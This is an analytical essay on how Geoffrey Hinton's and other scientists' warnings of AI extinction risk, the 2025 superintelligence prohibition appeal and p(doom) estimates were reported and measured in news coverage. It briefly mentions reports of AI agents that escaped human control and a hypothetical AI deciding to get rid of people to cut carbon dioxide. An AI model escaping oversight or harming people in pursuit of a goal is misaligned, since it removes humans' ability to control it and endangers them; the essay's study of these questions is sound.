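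China's premier, Li Qiang, announced an initiative for a global AI cooperation organisation at the opening of the World AI Conference, according to Sixth Tone. Hinton spoke at the same event, so his speech can't have prompted the plan. It is also unclear whether he needed the Nobel to be there. The Shanghai government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) counted 12 winners of major honours, including the Turing Award, in the audience.

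### The 2025 statement against superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a new appeal on 22 October 2025. Its press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories wanted to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and there was "strong public buy-in".

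The organisers named Bengio and Hinton at the top of the release and advertised "five Nobel Laureates". Besides Hinton, they listed the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 Peace Prize. Only Hinton had won for work on AI. By the time of the newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the Institute had eight laureates as signatories. Other signatories included Russell, Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

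The appeal went well beyond the 2023 extinction statement, which had proposed no remedy. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the earlier statement but did not sign the appeal. Hinton's position had shifted somewhat. On the day he won the Nobel, he told the Globe and Mail that AI's development was "never going to be stopped", according to the University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world*. That view is compatible with wanting to stop one kind of AI, but a prohibition is a much bigger request than money for research. Russell tried to soften the proposal by saying it was not a ban "in the usual sense".

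The Institute also published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted superintelligence delayed until scientists agreed it was safe. Its president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have got this figure by subtracting the 5 per cent who supported unregulated development, which would count everyone without an opinion as an opponent.

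Celebrities competed with the scientists for attention. AFP's headline, *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), listed celebrities first, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry before Hinton. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* still called Hinton a Turing Award winner a year after he won the Nobel Prize.

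No government has adopted the prohibition. The seven members of Congress whom the Institute listed had all left office. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* linked the bill to alarm about AI agents that had escaped human control. The statement may have made such a ban easier to propose, but the bill came eleven months later, after incidents that gave legislators a separate reason to propose one.

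### Other prizewinners

Hopfield shared the Nobel with Hinton but did not become a public authority on AI risk, so the prize alone was not enough to create one. On the day of the award he called recent advances "very unnerving", and Ahmed (2024) of AFP opened a story with that remark. According to Niemann, Borenstein and O'Brien, he had signed early petitions for strong control of AI, and he compared the technology to work on viruses and nuclear energy. The Institute's release a year later did not mention him. He was 91 and had never resigned from a technology company, so Hinton's earlier fame probably explains most of the difference between them.

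Bengio has no Nobel, but he chairs the international report and led part of the work on the EU code. Both roles are more substantial than any official role Hinton is known to have gained from his prize.

The other comparisons show that a prize is a poor guide to its winner's opinions. Hassabis also has a Nobel and signed the same extinction statement as Hinton, but he still runs an AI company. The Turing Award winners split over SB 1047, with LeCun against Hinton and Bengio. In March 2025 the award went to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for developing reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Sutton had already dismissed the case for extinction risk.

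The prize clearly led officials to mention Hinton, which is the first of the four levels, and Sanders's remark is reasonable but incomplete evidence for the second. The senators' briefing of September 2026 might count towards the third, but *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) names Sanders as its organiser, and Sanders had sought out Hinton before the Nobel. There is no evidence for the fourth level, a changed decision.

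### Whether a prize supports a forecast

Hinton won the Nobel Prize for discoveries about how networks learn, not for predictions about what they will do to humanity. How companies, armies and governments will use AI depends partly on economics and politics, in which he has no special training. His 2015 and 2023 estimates of when AI would match people were also decades apart, so at least one must be badly wrong. Academics are used to separating a prize from the winner's current ideas. The economist Eric Maskin, a 2007 laureate, told Harvard (2023) that his colleagues cared more about his current thinking than about a prize for old work.

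Another critic, who writes the newsletter Disconnect, had a different objection, to Hinton's priorities. In a Toronto Star article after the award, he called Hinton's perspective "very unhelpful" for dealing with AI's actual harms to workers and society. This objection would stand even if Hinton's forecasts were sound.

Hinton's best defence is that he knows the technology first-hand. In his December interview he said that scientists understand it much better than politicians do, though he admitted that scientists still disagree. He was also right about neural networks when almost everyone else in the field was wrong, but this is weak evidence that he is right about extinction. Prizes go to the stubborn people who turn out to be right, and Hinton himself tells young researchers that most ideas the field rejects are wrong.

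Hinton said that nobody knows whether people can control machines more intelligent than themselves, and that this uncertainty is a reason to do safety research. An official can accept that argument without trusting his forecasts. It is harder to justify citing the Nobel as support for a specific probability of extinction, such as the one he gave later that December, or for a claim that superintelligence is only a few years away. Likewise, the prizes LeCun and Sutton won do not show that the danger is remote.

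## How the press reported the scientists' estimates of extinction probability

In December 2024, shortly after collecting his Nobel Prize, Hinton told BBC radio that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was "10% to 20%". News outlets from London to Macau reported the estimate. AI researchers call such an estimate a p(doom), short for the probability of doom. The term has no agreed definition, so one person may mean extinction within ten years and another any permanent disaster within a century. To interpret a p(doom), a reader needs to know which outcome and period it covers, and whether it assumes some condition, such as AI becoming more capable than people.

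### What Hinton and Bengio said

| Occasion | Figure | Outcome | Period | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, Hinton on CBS | None | AI wipes out humanity | None | "Not inconceivable" |
| July 2023, Bengio to Australia's ABC | About 20% | "Catastrophic" | None for the total | Rests partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade |
| Probably early 2024, Hinton in a press interview | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | A "reasonable number" to give governments |
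| June 2024, Hinton at METR | More than 50%, or 10–20% | The "existential threat" | None | The lower figure allows for other people's opinions |
| 26 or 27 December 2024, Hinton on BBC radio | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years | His view had "not really" changed |
| April 2025, Hinton on CBS | 10–20% | AI takes over | None | A "wild guess" |
| July 2025, Hinton at the AI for Good summit | 20% | Everyone dies | 20 years | "Gut feelings" |
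| 28 December 2025, Hinton on CNN | 10–20% | AI takes over the world | "Eventually" | None reported |
| 9 September 2026, Hinton on BBC television | 10% | AI kills everyone | 10 years | "Nobody really knows" |

Hinton did not give a number at first. In the CBS interview of March 2023, he laughed, said that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable", and added, "That's all I'll say", according to the transcript *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

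Bengio explained more of his reasoning. He told the ABC that July that he had arrived at "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". He started from a 50 per cent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. He also thought it more likely than not that such AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two probabilities gives more than 25 per cent, so he must have allowed for something else too, perhaps attacks that fail. A reader who gives human-level AI only a 10 per cent chance in that decade, but accepts the rest of his reasoning, would get about 4 per cent. His figure was for catastrophe, which could leave many people alive, rather than for extinction.

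Hinton described the outcome most clearly in July 2025, because his interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, pressed him. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton confirms that he means a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies, not that 20 per cent of people will certainly die. Digital Watch's summary describes this much more vaguely as "catastrophic harm to humanity".

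At other times Hinton gave 10 to 20 per cent as the chance that AI would take over. Fortune reported those odds from the CBS interview of April 2025, and the transcription site Sozai summarised his CNN interview that December in similar terms. Takeover and extinction are different outcomes, but Hinton gave the same range for both. Read literally, the matching estimates suggest that hardly anyone would survive a takeover, but he more likely uses the range loosely for any very bad result. Reporters who confused takeover with extinction were partly following his example.

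### Why Hinton gives two figures

Hinton gave the "more than 50%" figure in a question session at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said this was what he actually thought, but he didn't usually say so because other people thought the risk was lower. He said a plausible figure that took account of the views of everyone he knew was "sort of 10 to 20%".

Hinton's own reasoning led him to the higher figure, but he thinks it sensible to believe the lower one because other informed people disagree with him. Many forecasters make the same adjustment, since they have some reason to suspect a mistake when most of their well-informed colleagues disagree.

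How far to adjust depends on the method, and Hinton did not describe one. Suppose he starts at 50 per cent and consults only LeCun, who has put the risk below 0.01 per cent. A simple average of 50 and 0.01 is about 25 per cent. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which here are 1 to 1 and roughly 1 to 10,000. That gives odds of about 1 to 100, or about 1 per cent. To reach 15 per cent with a weighted average, Hinton would have to weight his own view at about 30 per cent and LeCun's at about 70 per cent.

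Reporters should therefore quote Hinton's higher figure for how he reads the evidence and his lower figure for his overall judgement. Officials who average the lower figure with LeCun's would count the sceptics twice, because the lower figure already takes their views into account.

Campaigners have reason to quote the higher figure. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives Hinton's personal estimate of "more than 50 percent" and leaves out the adjusted one. News outlets mostly reported only the adjusted estimate, so their readers did not learn that Hinton had lowered it to allow for his critics' views.

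### From a radio answer to a headline

Hinton said much less on BBC radio than the headlines implied. Asked whether his views on a possible AI apocalypse had changed, he answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%," NDTV reported. Asked whether the odds had risen, he said, "If anything." He did not specify an outcome or a time period in either answer. Reporters added that he meant human extinction within 30 years, presumably taking those details from the question.

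The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) stated the outcome and period that Hinton's estimate covered, and included LeCun's opposing view, but its main news was that Hinton had become more worried. NDTV likewise reported an increase from 10 per cent. Hinton's "If anything" partly supports this, but he had already said 10 to 20 per cent at METR six months earlier, so "Not really" was the more accurate part of his answer.

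His earlier estimate of 10 per cent may also have covered a shorter period. In a press interview reposted by Today in the Markets, apparently from early 2024, he said he would tell governments there was a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. His later estimate of 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years is not clearly higher than that.

By 30 December the story had changed further. Macao News (2024) ran the headline *AI’s ‘godfather’ thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more likely*. The headline replaced extinction with "a catastrophe", omitted the probability, and presented "Not really" as a definite yes.

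Later writers repeated Hinton's estimate with varying accuracy. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, correctly gave the range, the outcome of extinction and the 30-year period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) kept extinction but left out the period. It also put Hinton's estimate beside Amodei's 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which might include disasters that people survive. Two weeks later, another Axios article, *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), described Hinton's figure as the chance of "societal collapse". Scribner was summarising a question from the podcast host Ezra Klein, so the change may have been Klein's. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) gave the outcome as extinction but replaced the 30 years with "the coming decades".

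In September 2026, Hinton himself changed the period covered by his estimate. The BBC's Newsnight asked him about a claim by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he replied, adding that nobody knew how to give a sensible estimate. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) quoted him correctly but described his view as "over 10%". The Chinese site ifeng attributed Hubinger's estimate to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic.

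By then journalists had been repeating Hinton's range for almost two years, which counts as borrowed wording, the second of the four levels of influence. But his figure had not made p(doom) a popular subject. According to Axios, it became one when Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views and Hubinger backed him, and extinction became an urgent question for lawmakers and investors as well as the public. Vennavally-Rao (2026) of the Canadian broadcaster CTV also observed, in *‘Really scary’*, that this warning had caught people's attention as earlier ones had not. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had been quoting much the same odds since 2024, so the new development was that people inside a leading laboratory were now quoting them.

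### What the figures mean per year

A reader can compare estimates that cover different periods by converting them to a yearly risk. Suppose that the risk is the same every year, and call it *r*. The chance of surviving *n* years is then (1 − *r*)^*n*. If the total risk over those years is *p*, the yearly risk is:

*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

For a 10 per cent risk over 30 years, the thirtieth root of 0.9 is about 0.9965, so *r* is about 0.35 per cent.

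| Hinton's estimate | Yearly risk at a constant rate |
|---|---|
| 10% over 20 years (probably early 2024) | 0.53% |
| 10–20% over 30 years (December 2024) | 0.35–0.74% |
| 20% over 20 years (July 2025) | 1.11% |
| 10% over 10 years (September 2026) | 1.05% |

As a yearly risk, the earlier 10 per cent falls in the middle of the December 2024 range, so the estimated risk had not clearly risen. The September 2026 figure is the same number as the bottom of that range but implies a yearly risk 1.4 to 3 times as high as the range did. If that risk continued for 30 years, the total would be about 27 per cent. An article that quotes "10%" without the time period therefore leaves out most of what changed.

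The calculation is useful for comparison, but a constant rate is a poor assumption for AI. It suits asteroid impacts, which are about as likely one year as the next. The danger from AI depends on what the systems can do, so most of the risk would come after they became much more capable. ifeng reported that Hinton told Newsnight he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or fewer. The risk in a given year also depends on what happened before it. If researchers learn to control AI that is more intelligent than people, the risk could fall sharply and stay low.

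Suppose AI poses no risk of extinction for ten years. AI more intelligent than people then arrives, and the total risk is 15 per cent over the next five years and zero after that. The correct estimate is zero for the first ten years and 15 per cent for either 20 or 30 years. Spreading the 15 per cent evenly over 30 years would wrongly put about 5 per cent in the first ten.

### What other researchers think

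Hinton adjusted his estimate for the opinions of people he knew, who may not be typical of the field. In January 2024, the research group AI Impacts published the results of the largest survey of AI researchers. It had invited about 20,000 people who had presented or published work at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and 2,778 (about 14 per cent) answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half of the respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 5 per cent or more.

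When the question covered only the next 100 years, the median was also 5 per cent, but the mean was 14.4, because a minority gave very high answers. Hinton's range is two to four times the median and covers less than a third of the time, so he is more worried than the typical respondent. He isn't an outlier, though, since roughly 40 per cent of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10 per cent, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

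The press simplified this result much as it had simplified Hinton's estimate. Headlines said that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. They left out "disempowerment", which people could survive, and presented the median answer as a shared belief, although the researchers were divided.

Some researchers criticised the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a learned society for AI, declined to take part because many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" point of view. Some questions required respondents to suppose that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered but later regretted it, because the question about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the former leader of Google's AI ethics team, criticised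 AI Impacts for leaving out AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that junior researchers, or people keen to be heard, were more likely to reply.

Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, answered that it was worth knowing whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern. Her team had also invited more people from more conferences than in earlier rounds. But a larger sample does not solve the problem Dietterich illustrates. If sceptics refuse to respond because of the wording, the median among those who reply will still be too high.

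Field's survey, despite its title, did not ask anyone for a p(doom), so it has no median to compare with Hinton's range. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, and acknowledged that people already interested in AI safety might have been more willing to reply. Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Those percentages add up to 120, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

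Field also found that the people least familiar with ideas from safety research tended to be the least concerned. The relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.23 for one of the main ideas. Familiarity may make people more concerned, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety. When Field gave respondents one of four short texts at random, including one by Russell, their opinions barely changed, which suggests that a well-known scientist's argument has little immediate effect on experts.

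### Whether the numbers mean anything

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told Klein in September 2026 that Hinton's 10 per cent estimate was "not grounded on science". "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he added, according to Scribner's report. He also called such predictions harmful because they might put young people off going to college. Huang is not neutral, since Nvidia profits from every new AI data centre, but he is right that nobody has calculated the figure. Hinton himself had told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess".

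Huang was less fair when he said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton was badly wrong in 2016, when he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he told Thompson that he had been off by roughly a factor of three. But he was right about neural networks. Constantin reported that Hinton told the Guardian in October 2026 that people had once dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents talking to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened."

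None of this tests the extinction estimate. A forecaster's 10 per cent predictions are reliable if about one in ten of them comes true, so checking them takes many predictions. Extinction can happen only once, and no one would be alive afterwards to check the estimate. Survival would be only weak evidence against the estimate, because someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent also gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving.

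The best argument for publishing numbers is that words hide disagreement, as the wording of the extinction statement did. Numbers also prompt useful questions, as when Thompson asked Hinton exactly who would die. Readers can also see when a scientist changes position, provided that reporters include the outcome and period each estimate covers.

The figure "10% to 20%" makes Hinton's estimate seem too precise, because it looks like the result of a measurement. Readers may assume that he could tell 10 per cent from 5. His looser statements probably describe his knowledge better. He said in the April 2025 CBS interview that the chance was more than 1 per cent and less than 99, and he told Newsnight that an estimate of 1 per cent would be silly.

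Hinton replied to Huang that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus if told that it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The argument applies to any risk too large to accept, and most people would also refuse at 2 per cent. But a passenger can wait for the next bus, while a country that stops developing AI gives up the technology's benefits and may still face danger from systems built elsewhere. The comparison therefore supports taking precautions more clearly than it supports stopping development.

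Several journalists gave readers context for the estimates. Scribner did this best, placing Hinton's "wild guess" directly after Huang's attack, under the label "Reality check". This showed readers that the two men disagreed less about where the figure came from than about whether to publish it. Axios explained that inside a laboratory 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as a safety warning. Snoswell and colleagues asked five experts whether AI posed an existential risk, and three said it did not. Five people are too few to represent the field, but their answers showed readers that Hinton's view was contested. In *AI risks*, for CBS, Pogue (2026) interviewed Hinton and also asked Andrew Ng whether the warnings should be taken seriously.

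Other reporters paid less attention to the number. Jason Ma (2025) led his Fortune report on Hinton's CNN interview with jobs. The following September, in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) focused on how a disaster might happen. In Hinton's example, a moderately intelligent system told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, while a really intelligent one would realise that its makers wanted a better world for people to live in. Readers can question each step of that argument, which they can't do with an estimate of "10% to 20%".

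## Whether news coverage of extinction risk changed

Journalists published many more articles about AI and human extinction in 2023 than in earlier years, mainly because they wrote much more about AI overall. There is little sign that extinction took up a larger share of AI coverage, and no good evidence that Hinton and Bengio were the main sources for coverage of extinction. Most of the evidence comes from content analyses, in which researchers categorize and count the contents of many articles.

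### The amount of coverage

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, eight American, five British and five Indian. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, about 6.4 times as many. The abstract calls the increase tenfold, which these figures don't support. The real increase could be even smaller than 6.4 times, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones.

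They counted 15 articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence before the release and 100 after it, roughly the same growth as for AI coverage as a whole. They did not count articles about extinction, and this was the closest measure they had. It is a rough guide at best, because a reporter can write about extinction without using the term, and OpenAI uses the term for its own business goal.

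Coverage of extinction risk was already growing before ChatGPT. The earliest British article Nerlich found in her database search dates from 2007. The subject became established in British newspapers in 2012, when Martin Rees and two others set up a centre at Cambridge to study existential risk, and the number of English-language articles rose clearly from about 2017. Nerlich ran her search on 8 June 2023, nine days after the extinction statement, and wrote that the discussion had exploded that year. Because she searched for the exact phrase "existential risk", she would have missed articles that described the danger only in other words, such as AI wiping out humanity.

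The number of articles about extinction risk almost certainly rose. AI coverage grew about sixfold, so articles about extinction would have increased as much even if their share of that coverage had stayed the same.

### The share of AI coverage

Ryazanov and colleagues studied news articles about AI using software that labels words by the kind of situation they describe. For example, it labels the verb "warn" as a warning. The researchers picked out 19 of these labels, called frames, that relate to danger. The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 per cent before ChatGPT to 44.8 per cent afterwards. The warning frame's share of all frames tripled.

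These figures are weaker evidence about extinction than they look, because the danger frames also cover theft, arrests and weapons. The average article also mentioned AI 11.8 times after the release, up from 8.8, which gave it more chances to contain a danger frame. But this can't explain the whole increase, because danger frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent.

The measures most closely related to extinction barely changed. The researchers found that the frame for catastrophes fell from 0.13 to 0.12 per cent of all frames, while the frame for killing rose from 0.09 to 0.12 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. In each half of the year, about 1.9 per cent of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence.

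Two of the researchers also read 400 sentences that contained danger frames, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from sentences about practical dangers such as fraud and abuse, but the share about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to almost 30 per cent of the later sentences. Some of these probably echoed warnings about extinction, though a phrase as vague as "AI risks" could refer to many other dangers.

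### Extinction beside jobs, misinformation and other harms

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, directly compared coverage of existential risk with coverage of other harms. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by national news outlets in 27 countries. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify articles that described at least one harm, which yielded 16,312, and then to summarise the harms and sort them into categories. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 of the summaries by hand to check the model's output.

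| Harm | Share of articles that described any harm |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, including lost jobs | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Effects on the mind, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Loss of privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

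Articles that described several harms are counted in more than one row. Economic harm appeared about three and a half times as often as existential risk, which featured in fewer than 3 per cent of all the AI articles collected. The existential risk category includes loss of control and systems whose aims conflict with human interests, as well as extinction.

The true figure for existential risk is probably a little lower, nearer 6 per cent if GPT-4o made the same errors throughout as it did in the hand-coded sample. In that sample, it found 95 per cent of the existential risks, but a quarter of the summaries it put in that category belonged elsewhere. The instructions printed in the paper define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone copied the wrong definition, but GPT-4o's results on the sample suggest that it relied on the category's name instead.

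Existential risk was more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1 per cent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 per cent). It was also more common in Europe (9.0 per cent) than in North America (6.7 per cent), where Hinton and Bengio live. If the two men's local fame had driven the coverage, one would expect it to be more common in North America, though the two regions' newspapers differ in many other ways.

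*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, gives a figure that looks much higher. It covered 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period, this time using seven risk categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the United States, 20.0 per cent of articles came under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 37.3 per cent, malicious use in 31.1 per cent and misinformation in 19.5 per cent.

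The safety category, which makes up a fifth of the American articles, covers ordinary weaknesses as well as extinction, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. Left-leaning outlets concentrated on these weaknesses, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about loss of control and the end of humanity. The American articles overlap with those in the 27-country study, so the two sets are not independent evidence.

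### Whether the attention lasted

Press interest in AI risks in general did last. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 for ones mentioning both AI and a word related to risk. Their share rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with the sharpest growth after 2022. Some of these articles were not about dangers from AI, because the search words included general terms such as "uncertainty" and "crisis".

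Coverage of extinction is hard to find in that growth. Shen used software to group the articles into 18 recurring topics, kept the 14 that were relevant enough to AI risk, and matched them to the MIT categories. None matched the category that includes loss of control. But the Journal published a story headed "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction", which Shen uses as a coding example. Evidently, such stories were too rare to form a topic, or the software grouped them under another one.

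Studies of other newspapers had similar results. The Virginia Tech thesis *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025) examined 300 randomly chosen articles from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. Its eight main themes included a possible AI bubble, misinformation, work and the environment. None was named for extinction, though a few articles about it could have come under ethics or policy. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal most often discussed the technology's effects on society and the economy.

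The press continued to cover AI heavily. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 articles about generative AI in mainstream European online media between January 2022 and July 2025. But none of these researchers published a monthly count of extinction stories, so their work doesn't show how far coverage of extinction risk fell after the spring of 2023, or when.

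News coverage of extinction risk probably fell after 2023. Hinton's Nobel Prize and his December 2024 estimate of the risk each brought a new round of headlines, which suggests that coverage rose with events and then faded. Axios also reported in September 2026 that extinction had become an urgent question, which it would be unlikely to do if the subject had stayed prominent since 2023.

### Did the press exaggerate the danger?

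Ryazanov and colleagues concluded that coverage had become more cautious and "even alarmist". *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová's (2025) dissertation on British news, examines how the press portrayed AI as an existential risk and what part it played in building myths about technology. She notes that such myths can also work as marketing. She analysed articles from significant moments in the debate, which suits a study of how the argument works but can't show how common the argument was.

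Other researchers found more restraint in the coverage. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek and colleagues (2026) examined how three leading American dailies presented the benefits and drawbacks of AI and which sources they cited. They found that the tone was mostly cautious and that journalists wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. Allaham and colleagues likewise judged that the press was more concerned with harms people could already see than with public figures' warnings of superintelligence.

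These findings are compatible. Some headlines exaggerated, as the reporting of Hinton's probability estimates shows, but they made up a small part of newspaper coverage of AI. That small share does not settle whether the press exaggerated. Devoting 6 or 7 per cent of articles about harm to extinction is too much if the risk is negligible, but arguably too little if Hinton is roughly right.

The charge that journalists deferred to industry has better support. *Disappointment or hype?* also found that articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They rejected the claim that journalists had systematically hyped AI, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. But they found that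 all three papers treated AI's arrival as unavoidable and its outcome as uncertain. Magalhães thought this had served large technology companies, and he wanted more space for people who had long opposed the way companies were introducing AI.

All three papers also compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Critics of the extinction statement had already argued that such alarm makes the technology sound powerful, so a reporter who led with Altman's warning could both frighten readers and promote Altman's industry.

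### Who the sources were

None of the larger studies counts how often journalists quoted Hinton or Bengio about extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues found that language about people making statements became more common after ChatGPT's release, but they did not identify the speakers. Language about leaders, mostly executives, politicians and heads of government, grew by about 70 per cent as a share of all frames. This suggests that leaders became more prominent in AI coverage, but it does not show whether scientists became less prominent.

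A few people had long dominated the coverage in Canada, where Bengio was already a regular source, and elsewhere. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research on Britain and the United States in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space. They also cite a study of 3,098 articles from four British and American outlets. Cade Metz, the reporter who broke the news of Hinton's departure, had written more than 200 of them. When so few journalists write so much of the coverage, a scientist they already know has an advantage.

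*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to 25 October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. It classed 31 as mainly about short-term risk, 11 as mainly about long-term or existential risk, and 32 as not mainly about risk. Articles on short-term risk increased most after ChatGPT's release, while those on long-term risk increased only modestly.

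Academics wrote eight of the 11 Swedish articles on long-term risk, but none of them was a computer scientist. They came from fields such as mathematics, economics and philosophy, and one mathematician wrote four of the articles. Politicians and campaign groups wrote none. One article, which accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette, appeared on 18 February 2023, more than two months before Hinton's warning.

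The sample is small, and one of the researchers had co-written two of the articles, including one whose title says that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems. A colleague coded those two. The study counts authors but not the people they cite, so Swedish writers could have relied on Hinton or Bengio without either man appearing in the figures.

The two men may well have been the main sources in some weeks. Coverage focused on Hinton in the first days of May 2023, but by the end of the month most of the headlines examined earlier attributed the extinction statement to industry.

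### Why the counts cannot isolate Hinton and Bengio

The frame study compares the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after it, ending on 31 May 2023. Hinton gave his warning on 1 May, so five of the six later months came before it. The extinction statement appeared on 30 May, a day before the study period ended.

This dilutes any effect he had. If his warning raised the share of articles with danger frames by 12 percentage points in May, and each month had the same number of articles, the six-month average would rise by only two points. A reader could not distinguish that rise from the effect of ChatGPT. The two international studies have the opposite problem because they combine almost three years into a single figure.

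A simple monthly count would not be enough either, because it could not separate the effects of the pause letter, Hinton's departure, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement, which all came within about ten weeks.

### A better test

Researchers could do much better with daily counts from newspaper archives. They would choose a fixed set of outlets, including paywalled ones such as the New York Times, and collect every article about AI from January 2023 to the end of 2025. Software could find phrases such as "human extinction", "existential threat" and "wipe out humanity", and people could remove false matches, such as articles about an existential threat to Google's search business. Researchers should count copies of the same news agency story as one editorial decision and separately record how many outlets carried it.

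The researchers would also need a comparison topic whose coverage changed with general interest in AI but not in response to Hinton. Jobs and misinformation are poor choices because he talked about both that week. Privacy would work better because it appeared in the news often enough for daily counts and was not among the dangers in Metz's first story.

The numbers in this example are invented. In the last ten days of April, the outlets publish an average of four extinction articles and ten privacy articles a day. From 1 to 3 May, before the White House meeting, they publish 14 and 12 a day. Extinction coverage has grown by a factor of 3.5 and privacy coverage by a factor of 1.2. The first factor divided by the second is about 2.9, so there were almost three times as many extinction articles as expected from general interest in AI. Repeating the calculation for ordinary dates would show how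 often a jump that large happens by chance, and repeating it for 16 May would allow a comparison with Altman.

The method would work less well for 30 May, because scientists and executives signed the same statement on the same day. For that date, the researchers would have to record whom each article's headline names and whom it quotes first on extinction, with separate categories for Hinton and Bengio, other scientists, executives, campaigners, politicians and critics. The New Protagonist Network did something similar for Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, categorizing everyone mentioned or quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024.

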